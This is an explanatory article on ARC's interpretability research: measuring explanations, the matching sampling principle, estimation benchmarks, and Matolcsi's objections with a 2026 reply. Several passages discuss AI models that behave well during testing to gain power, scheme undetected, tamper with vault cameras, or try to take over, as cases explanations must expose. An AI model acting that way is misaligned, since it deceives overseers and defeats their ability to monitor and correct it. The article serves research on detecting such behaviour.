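With 31 million dimensions, moving 1% further in every direction multiplies the volume by about 10^134,000. A few unusually long directions can contain nearly all of the volume, and random sampling tends to miss them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore used information from the training algorithm to favor directions in which the weights could probably move further. This gave larger and more accurate estimates, but they say it is still unclear how close these are to the true volume.

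The estimate of 1.2 billion bits is higher than the limit from the weights, which is 31 million × 32 = 992 million bits. One reason may be that the method still misses much of the volume. It also counts only networks near this one, so it leaves out any that behave the same way with very different weights. In addition, the limit treats every string of 32 bits per weight as equally likely, whereas the estimate uses the starting distribution, in which large weights are extremely rare.

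The two quantities also measure different things. Bits of optimization depend on how many networks would do as well, including those that make different predictions. Scherlis and Belrose counted only networks with nearly the same predictions. They found that the volume these networks occupy grew at a steady rate with the permitted divergence, which implies that raising the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.1 nats would lower the bit count by about 50 million.

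Measuring the divergence on different text would also change the number. Scherlis and Belrose suggest using a narrow set of inputs, such as math problems, to learn how difficult those problems are for the model. A similar calculation might show how many bits of optimization went into a single behavior, which would be more useful here than a total for the whole model.

They also compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained to perform badly on certain held-out images. The second classifier occupied a smaller volume, so it took more bits to specify. If this holds more generally, the full-understanding standard would allow more surprise in explanations of networks that generalize badly. That seems reasonable for a network that has memorized many separate cases, since its explanation would have to list them.

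### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a different standard for practical work. An explanation should let someone estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same computation. ARC's conjecture that this is always possible is the matching sampling principle. ARC's version is roughly this:

> For every architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation at most about the size of the weights. Given this explanation and the time it takes to run the network N times, the estimator mechanistically estimates the network's average output. Its average squared error over random contexts is no larger than that of N random samples.

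An explanation is good enough if it estimates the network's behavior at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same amount of time. For example, if a network answers YES half the time, 10,000 random runs estimate that rate with a typical error of 0.5 percentage points, so an explanation has to achieve an error no larger than that in the time those runs would take.

ARC divides each input into a context and a remainder so that the explanation can't simply state the answer. The explanation has to be ready before someone draws a context at random, and the estimator then has to give the average output for that context. With 100-bit contexts, there are more than 10^30 averages, one for each context, which is too many for the explanation to list.

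"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition, but ARC uses it for estimates deduced from the network's structure, like the heuristic estimates described earlier. Only an algorithm has to use the explanation, so it can be as large and unreadable as the network, and the standard doesn't depend on a human vocabulary.

### Why ARC chose sampling as the benchmark

ARC previously had no particular benchmark for deciding when its estimates were good enough. Researchers can check by experiment or proof whether a method matches sampling, and ARC generally considers this easier than reaching a full understanding. Matching sampling is also directly useful for estimating the probability of rare catastrophes.

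ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 1 in 10^18, so sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find a single case. Someone who knew about the conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

ARC supports the principle by arguing that any surprise sampling can detect should have a cause that an explanation can describe. For example, "(a and b) and (b and c)" is true for 1/8 of random inputs. Treating the two halves as unrelated gives an estimate of 1/16, and noting that both halves use b corrects it.

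On some networks, an estimator can do only a little better than sampling. Take the circuit in which only 10 bits matter. With time for 512 runs, an estimator designed around those 10 bits can check half of the 1,024 cases and assume the rest split evenly. Its expected squared error is about a quarter of sampling's. ARC hopes that methods able to match sampling on every network will beat it by a wide margin on trained ones, which have more structure to use.

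Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. It would imply, for instance, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategies, without having them play.

### Results so far

ARC's first results in 2025 were for randomly generated problems that involved no learning. One problem was to estimate how often a random point satisfies many random linear conditions at once. Similar methods worked for random logical formulas and for the permanents of random matrices, and ARC has since described a more general version.

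Wu and colleagues' 2026 results for random networks are stronger. They proved that, at a fixed depth and for small enough errors, their method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of units per layer. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and sufficiently wide networks. In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at the most detailed setting tested. Whether the method beats sampling can therefore depend on the computing budget as well as the network.

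The mechanistic method's advantage over sampling was especially clear for rare events. In one test, sampling was limited to 5,695 runs, which made it nearly useless for events much rarer than 1 in 5,695. With a similar amount of computation, the mechanistic method had a typical error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC says its method often takes longer to run than sampling, because it has not seriously tried to optimize the code for the hardware. ARC also says the new benchmark led it to details that made the method accurate. When Wu and colleagues removed two of these details, the error no longer shrank as the networks became wider.

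### Beating sampling without an explanation

A method can beat random sampling without explaining anything about the network. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing inputs that are spread more evenly than random ones, and this outperformed random sampling by a factor of up to about 10.

Another example is ARC's public contest, announced in AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, which invites entrants to predict the average values of a random network's units with any method, including sampling. In the first phase, skye_nygaard (2026) reported in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* a squared error about 2.7 times smaller than the sampling reference. The entry used a faster way to multiply matrices and the same set of inputs for every network.

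The figure comes from the entrant's own write-up, but it illustrates why accuracy and computing time aren't enough. An estimate made this way doesn't explain why the network behaves as it does. The principle's requirement that the method be mechanistic has to exclude such estimates, but ARC hasn't defined "mechanistic".

The contest has also moved to larger networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, and the second uses 16 layers of 1,024 units. The second phase closes on October 17, 2026.

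### Trained networks and real data

Trained networks remain the main gap. ARC's analyses easily beat sampling on the ten-weight network and roughly matched it on the 32-weight network. ARC says matching sampling on the 432-weight network would be a major research breakthrough. It has also made partial progress on wide networks with one hidden layer, where training changes only the final weights.

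The principle is only that a suitable explanation exists, not that anyone can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, in which an algorithm tracks the training and builds the explanation alongside the network, using no more than about as much computation as the training does. Tracking the training could also supply facts that are hard to recover from the finished weights. For example, if training tried many random candidates and kept an unusually lucky one, the explanation could record that.

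Another limitation is that the methods need a mathematical description of the input distribution, such as independent draws from a bell curve. Researchers could rerun the estimate for a different known distribution, but it might no longer match the result from sampling. For most real data, such as text from the web, they have only examples, so they can't yet apply the standard to a language model's performance on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

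In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include automatically finding explanations for models trained on real-world data. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

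## Whether a threshold can decide which facts a model knows

If researchers agreed on a measure and a passing mark despite these problems, they would still have to decide which facts to say the model knows. They could require a fact to appear in every passing explanation, in at least one, or in the best one, and each choice gives different results.

### Facts in every passing explanation

An explanation can be treated as a list of facts, each of which accounts for a fixed share of the behavior. The shares of all the facts add up to 100%, and an explanation passes if its facts account for at least 1 − ε. If any passing explanation omits a fact with share s, then the list of all the other facts also passes. That list accounts for 1 − s, so it passes exactly when s is no larger than ε. A fact therefore appears in every passing explanation exactly when its share is larger than ε.

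Requiring each fact's share to exceed ε puts a low limit on how many facts a model can know. If ε is 0.1%, fewer than 1,000 facts can qualify, because the shares add up to 100%. The limit is the same for a network with ten thousand weights and one with a trillion.

Suppose the behavior depends equally on 10,000 facts, each with a share of 0.01%. A passing explanation can leave out any ten of them. Every passing explanation therefore contains at least 9,990 of the facts, but no fact appears in every one, so by this test the model knows none of them. If we lower ε to just under 0.01%, the test counts them all as known. The billion kinds of object permanence caused false alarms for the same reason.

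The test does count the model as knowing some vaguer claims. A passing explanation can't leave out eleven of the facts, so it has to include at least one of any eleven. The model would then know that "at least one of these eleven is true" without knowing any of them individually, even though it uses all eleven. ARC has suggested a related challenge for interpretability methods. A language model that answers yes when asked whether at least one of two propositions is true may do so because it thinks the first is true or because it thinks the second is, and a good method should be able to tell which.

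### The lottery paradox

Philosophers have a similar problem with belief. According to the Lockean thesis, which Richard Foley named after John Locke, it is rational to believe a claim exactly when it is rational to be confident enough in it. Suppose the threshold is 99%. In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Ticket 1 has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it is rational to believe that it will lose, and the same is true of every other ticket. If it is also rational to believe the conjunction of one's beliefs, then it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose, even though one is certain to win.

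In the example with 10,000 facts, "an explanation can pass without this fact" is true of each fact but not of all of them together. Kyburg's solution was to drop the rule about conjunctions, so that someone can believe each ticket will lose without believing they all will. A researcher who took this approach would say of each fact that the model doesn't know it, but wouldn't conclude that the model knows none of them. This is harder to accept than in the lottery, because the researcher already knows exactly how much each fact contributes, while beliefs about tickets are guesses about an unknown draw, one of which will be wrong.

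Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief keeps the rule about conjunctions, but makes belief depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. It is rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose if the only possibilities under consideration are that it wins and that it loses, but not if each ticket's win is a separate possibility. Explanations have the same problem. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 facts are the birth years of 100 composers. Someone who lists them as a single fact, "when these composers were born", gives that fact a share of 1%, well above an ε of 0.1%. The model then knows when the composers were born, but not when any one of them was born.

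### Facts in at least one passing explanation

If a model counts as knowing a fact whenever at least one passing explanation includes it, irrelevant facts will count too. Researchers could exclude them by considering only minimal explanations, which fail if any fact is removed. But whether one fact counts would then depend on how people describe the others.

Suppose four facts have shares of 50%, 49.90%, 0.05% and 0.05%, and an explanation has to account for at least 99.92%. The two large facts total only 99.90%, so an explanation also needs one of the small ones. Each small fact therefore appears in a minimal explanation and counts as known to the model. Now suppose someone describes the second and third facts as a single fact with a share of 49.95%. The two largest facts now total 99.95%, so the remaining small fact no longer appears in any minimal explanation. It no longer counts as known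 to the model, although neither the network nor the fact has changed.

### A fact that helps on one token in ten million

The remaining option is to look only at the best explanation, which requires a rule for when a rare fact is worth including. Suppose a language model knows an obscure poet's birthplace. Knowing this saves 5 bits on the one token in ten million where the birthplace comes up, or 0.0000005 bits per token on average.

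Suppose also that the gap between the baseline's loss and the full model's is 6 bits per token. An explanation that recovers 99.9% of this gap has a loss 0.006 bits per token higher than the full model's. That is 12,000 times what knowing the birthplace saves, so the explanation can leave out the birthplace and almost 12,000 other facts that each save as much.

With description length or surprise accounting, we can ask whether the fact saves more bits than it adds to the explanation. If including it adds 50 bits, the answer depends on the size of the dataset:

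| Tokens in the dataset | Times the fact comes up | Bits saved | Net change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 5 | 45 bits higher |
| 100 million | 10 | 50 | no change |
| 1 billion | 100 | 500 | 450 bits lower |
| 10 trillion | 1 million | 5 million | about 5 million bits lower |

The fact belongs in the best explanation only if it comes up more than ten times. On 10 trillion tokens, leaving out all 12,000 facts would require 60 billion extra bits, even though the explanation would still score 99.9% on loss recovered.

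It isn't obvious which dataset to use. One reason to use the training data is that training selected the weights for their performance on it. But two training runs on different amounts of text could in principle end with identical weights, and it would be strange to say that one of the resulting models knew the poet's birthplace and the other didn't. We could instead measure the average over the whole input distribution, but that has no fixed number of tokens. As the sample grows, every fact that saves anything eventually passes the threshold, however rare it is.

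### Scoring each fact by the bits it saves

Researchers could avoid a threshold for whole explanations by scoring each fact separately. They would remove one fact from the full explanation, count how many more bits it takes to describe the errors, and say that the model knows the fact if that number is above zero (or above the number of bits needed to state the fact). The poet's birthplace would then be scored by the bits it saves, regardless of how much else the model does.

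This fails when two facts support the same prediction. Suppose a text says that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital, and the next token is "Paris". A model could predict this from the fact that Paris is the capital of France or from the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. If either fact is enough, removing only one doesn't make the prediction worse, so both score zero.

Other facts are useful only together. To predict where a writer was born from "she was born in the capital of her home country, Peru's neighbor", a model needs to know both which country is meant and what its capital is. The scores depend on whether we remove a fact from the full explanation or add it to an empty one. Here they are for a prediction that saves 5 bits:

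| How to score a fact | Either fact is enough | Both facts are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the full explanation | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| Add it to an empty explanation | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| Average over both orders of adding the facts | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

The last row is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who produced it. It is the only one of the three whose scores always add up to the 5 bits saved. But it divides the credit among all the facts that could do the same job, so each fact scores less when there are more of them. If a model had 20 separate ways to predict "Paris", each would score only 0.25 bits.

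ARC's always-TRUE circuit contains two patterns that are useful mainly together. Removing the pattern of NOTs from the full explanation raises total surprise by 91.25 bits, and removing the pattern of ANDs and ORs raises it by 84.17. These add up to about 175 bits, but removing both patterns raises the total by only 84.25. The Shapley values are about 45.7 bits for the NOTs and 38.6 for the ANDs and ORs, which add up to the increase from removing both, apart from rounding.

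Redundancy is also a problem for the test that requires a fact to appear in every passing explanation. Even when ε is zero, the strictest threshold, an explanation can predict "Paris" perfectly with either fact, so neither fact appears in every passing explanation.

Scoring groups of facts would show that removing both worsens the score by 5 bits. But that result would show only that the model knows at least one of them, and the number of possible groups doubles with each added fact.

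### How much a model memorizes

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how many bits of their training data language models store. It distinguishes unintended memorization, which is information about a specific dataset, from generalization, which is information about the process that produced the data. For example, if a sentence takes 60 bits to encode given complete general knowledge of English, and 45 bits given a particular model as well, that model has memorized about 15 bits about the sentence.

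Random data make the measurement simpler because they contain no general pattern, so anything the model learns about them is memorization. As Morris and colleagues trained models on more random data, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off. They estimate the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At that rate, the largest model they trained, with 1.5 billion parameters, could hold 5.4 billion bits, enough for 108 million facts at 50 bits each. Under the rule that a fact's share must be above 0.1%, the same model would know fewer than 1,000 facts.

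When trained on ordinary text, models memorized until they reached capacity. Unintended memorization then fell as they began to generalize, so a model trained on a larger dataset can end up with less information about any particular text in it.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more memorized text word for word when the model is larger, the text appears more often in the training data, or the prompt is longer. Prompt length doesn't affect what the weights contain. If a model completes a passage after 500 tokens but not after 50, the passage was stored in some form in both cases, but whether it counts as memorized depends on which prompt is used.

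A model can store bits without knowing facts. For example, a memorized random string takes up many bits but contains no claim that could be true or false. A model can also memorize a false claim that appears often on the web. Much of what we would normally call knowledge, such as that unsupported objects fall, is information about how the world produces the data. Morris and colleagues count this as generalization, so their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter doesn't measure how many facts of that kind a model can learn.

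### Standards for attributing beliefs

Another approach is to start from what it takes for something in a model to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for an internal representation, drawing on philosophy and machine learning. In rough terms, they are:

- Accuracy: the representation should mostly mark true statements as true, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to be well informed.
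- Coherence: its verdicts on related statements should fit together logically.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on it when producing its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein use earlier experiments to argue that each criterion has limitations when used alone. For example, a researcher might train a probe, a small extra network that reads activations, to tell true statements from false ones. The probe could be very accurate because the activations contain enough information to work out the answer, even if the model never uses that information. Flexible maps in causal abstraction have the same problem.

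Scoring a fact by the bits it saves comes closest to testing accuracy and use, but it doesn't test coherence. Suppose a model reliably completes "The poet was born in" with "1847", but outputs "yes" when asked whether she was alive in 1840. The fact saves bits on the first sentence, so it gets a positive score, but most people would hesitate to say the model knows when she was born.

Accuracy also can't be judged from the model's output alone. One of ARC's test cases is a story in which a character answers a factual question incorrectly. The model may have written the wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, or because it predicts that the character doesn't know it or would lie. In the second case the model may know the answer, and an explanation of its output should include this.

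For the vault, uniformity and use are especially important. A representation of "the diamond is in the vault" should mean the same thing whether or not someone has tampered with the camera, and the predictor should use it to predict what the camera will show. These criteria identify the right kind of evidence, but each can be partly met. A representation might be accurate on 95% of statements or influence half of the relevant predictions, so someone still has to decide where to set the threshold.

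### Why "Obama" follows "Barack"

Most of these examples involve facts that a model learns from data about the world. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, came to think that ARC's plan was most likely to fail on such facts. That year he explained his objections in a series of posts, which ARC recommended to readers who wanted to understand the obstacles it faces.

His simplest example is that GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama". A president had that name because of historical events, and GPT-2 doesn't contain that history. In an explanation of GPT-2, the connection between the two words is therefore an empirical regularity, a pattern in the data that the network has learned and that nothing inside it explains further.

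If an explanation may contain unexplained regularities, someone has to decide which ones to allow. An explanation that could include "The model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as an unexplained pattern wouldn't reveal whether the model behaves well only because it seeks power and has inferred that good behavior during testing will help it get power. Matolcsi wanted explanations to break this pattern down into such reasons but to accept the "Obama" pattern without further explanation. He saw no way to define a measure that would treat the two differently.

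A measure can also require too much of an explanation. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory that connects them. By most ordinary standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search for the best explanation might therefore end up rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't know. Such discoveries could take far more computation than training the model did, and the search might run out of compute before it reaches the parts of the model that matter for safety.

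Restricting the search to what happens inside the model wouldn't solve this, because a model's workings can have causes it doesn't know about, just as people often don't know the causes of their own behavior. Matolcsi concluded that the measure would have to reward explaining only what the model itself understands. He doubted that this idea makes sense, and thought it clearly didn't for a small network that finds the second-largest number in a list.

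If a model solves problems with an outside tool, such as a programming language, a full explanation of its success has to include why the tool works. ARC answered that the explanation needs to include only as much about the tool as the model knows. But ARC also wanted to explain why the model actually succeeds, rather than why it expects to succeed, and Matolcsi never understood how an explanation limited to the model's knowledge could do that.

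Some explanations also rely on the goals of people or other AI systems. We expect a store's shelves to have food because the staff are competent and their job is to stock them, even if we don't know how they do it. Similarly, we could explain that the vault's cameras show the diamond because a competent AI system is trying to make them show it. This explanation would be true whether the system protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras, so it would miss the one difference that matters.

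One defense of ARC's plan was that training already solves a similar problem. Nobody tells a language model to memorize the name "Obama" but to derive the fall of apples and pears from a more general rule. Training reduces the loss, and the model ends up with a workable mixture of memorized facts and general rules. A good measure of explanations might treat as basic whatever training treats as basic. However, training only has to find a model that predicts well, whether or not the model is scheming. The search for explanations would also have to reveal scheming that doesn't affect training performance, without spending effort on the countless other details that don't affect it either.

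### A reply from ARC in 2026

In 2026 someone who had recently returned to ARC replied to Matolcsi's first post. The commenter was very probably Paul Christiano, since *Returning to ARC* distinguishes "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery" in nearly the same words as the reply.

According to the reply, ARC no longer accepts unexplained regularities in purely computational systems. It had once expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This was worrying because an explanation that could assume the value of a queen might also assume that a model tells the truth. ARC now aims to derive such facts, for example by calculating how much losing a queen reduces a chess network's chance of winning.

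This also means that a single explanation should describe all the structure a network has learned, rather than answer one chosen question. An estimator would use this explanation to answer questions about the network, as in the matching sampling principle. Unstructured details can be left out of the explanation because the estimator can work through more of them when it has more time. A very specific question that takes n bits to ask may require up to n further bits of advice.

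Facts about the world, such as how often people ask for homework help, still have to come from data, because nobody can deduce them from a network's weights. ARC has argued that it is safe to learn these facts from samples, since the world, unlike the network, hasn't been optimized to look good to overseers.

Suppose a network flags any number above 3, and the numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0, but we don't know the average. The network then flags 0.135% of them. If we estimated that rate by running the network on 1,000 samples, we would typically be off by about 86%, because only one or two samples would be above 3. Using the same samples to estimate the average, and then calculating the rate from the network's rule, would reduce the typical error to about 10%. This calculation relies on knowing that the numbers follow a bell curve.

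For language models, the hope is to learn a large collection of simple facts about the data and derive the model's performance from them. According to the reply, this doesn't require a line between what to explain and what to assume, because preferring simpler facts is enough. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the model. But "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it as a fact about the data requires describing the model. No ordinary learning method would choose it as a hypothesis about the world when simpler facts, together with the model's weights, already account for the behavior.

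### What the reply leaves open

The reply says more clearly what to explain in a network that works entirely inside a computer, such as a chess program: everything the network has learned. But ARC can't yet produce such explanations, and has done little work on real data. Another ARC researcher had earlier agreed with Matolcsi that realistic applications can't avoid empirical regularities, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

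Preferring simple facts also doesn't settle the case of the apples and the Moon. Suppose the model knows that apples fall and how the Moon moves, but not the law of gravity from which both follow. If each fact takes 40 bits to state and the law takes 60, the simplest account of the data uses the law and saves 20 bits. That account may still predict the model's performance perfectly, but someone who used it to infer what the model knows would wrongly conclude that the model knows about gravity.

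The reply acknowledges that researchers must still choose which facts about the data to learn. It proposes learning everything that helps predict the model's loss, which should include at least everything the model could have learned about the world. This is a reasonable way to avoid missing facts, but the result may also include facts the model didn't learn. To find out which facts the model did learn, researchers would have to examine the other half of the explanation, the account of the model's weights. A full account would presumably show two separate rules for apples and the Moon, with no law connecting them.

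The assumption that the data haven't been optimized to mislead is also doubtful in some settings. Language models increasingly read text written by other AI systems, and may work alongside copies of themselves. If those systems were trying to deceive their overseers, samples of their behavior would be no more trustworthy than samples of the model's own behavior.

Even a complete explanation wouldn't contain a list of the facts a model knows. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that an explanation of a chess program would never include the statement that the program isn't trying to win. It would give a lower probability of winning in games where the program doesn't try, because it has to include how trying leads to winning. Similarly, an explanation of a model wouldn't include the statement that the model was trying to take over, but the probability it gives of an investigation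 finding something horribly wrong should rise sharply when the model tried.

For these purposes, nobody has to decide whether the model knows anything, unless a takeover is so well hidden that even an investigation wouldn't find it. The same difficulty arises with the vault, where the question has to be about the diamond, not about what anyone will observe. Christiano wants to define the diamond's presence as the property that causes certain patterns in the observations. He has some ideas about why this should work, but calls them "far from a complete story".
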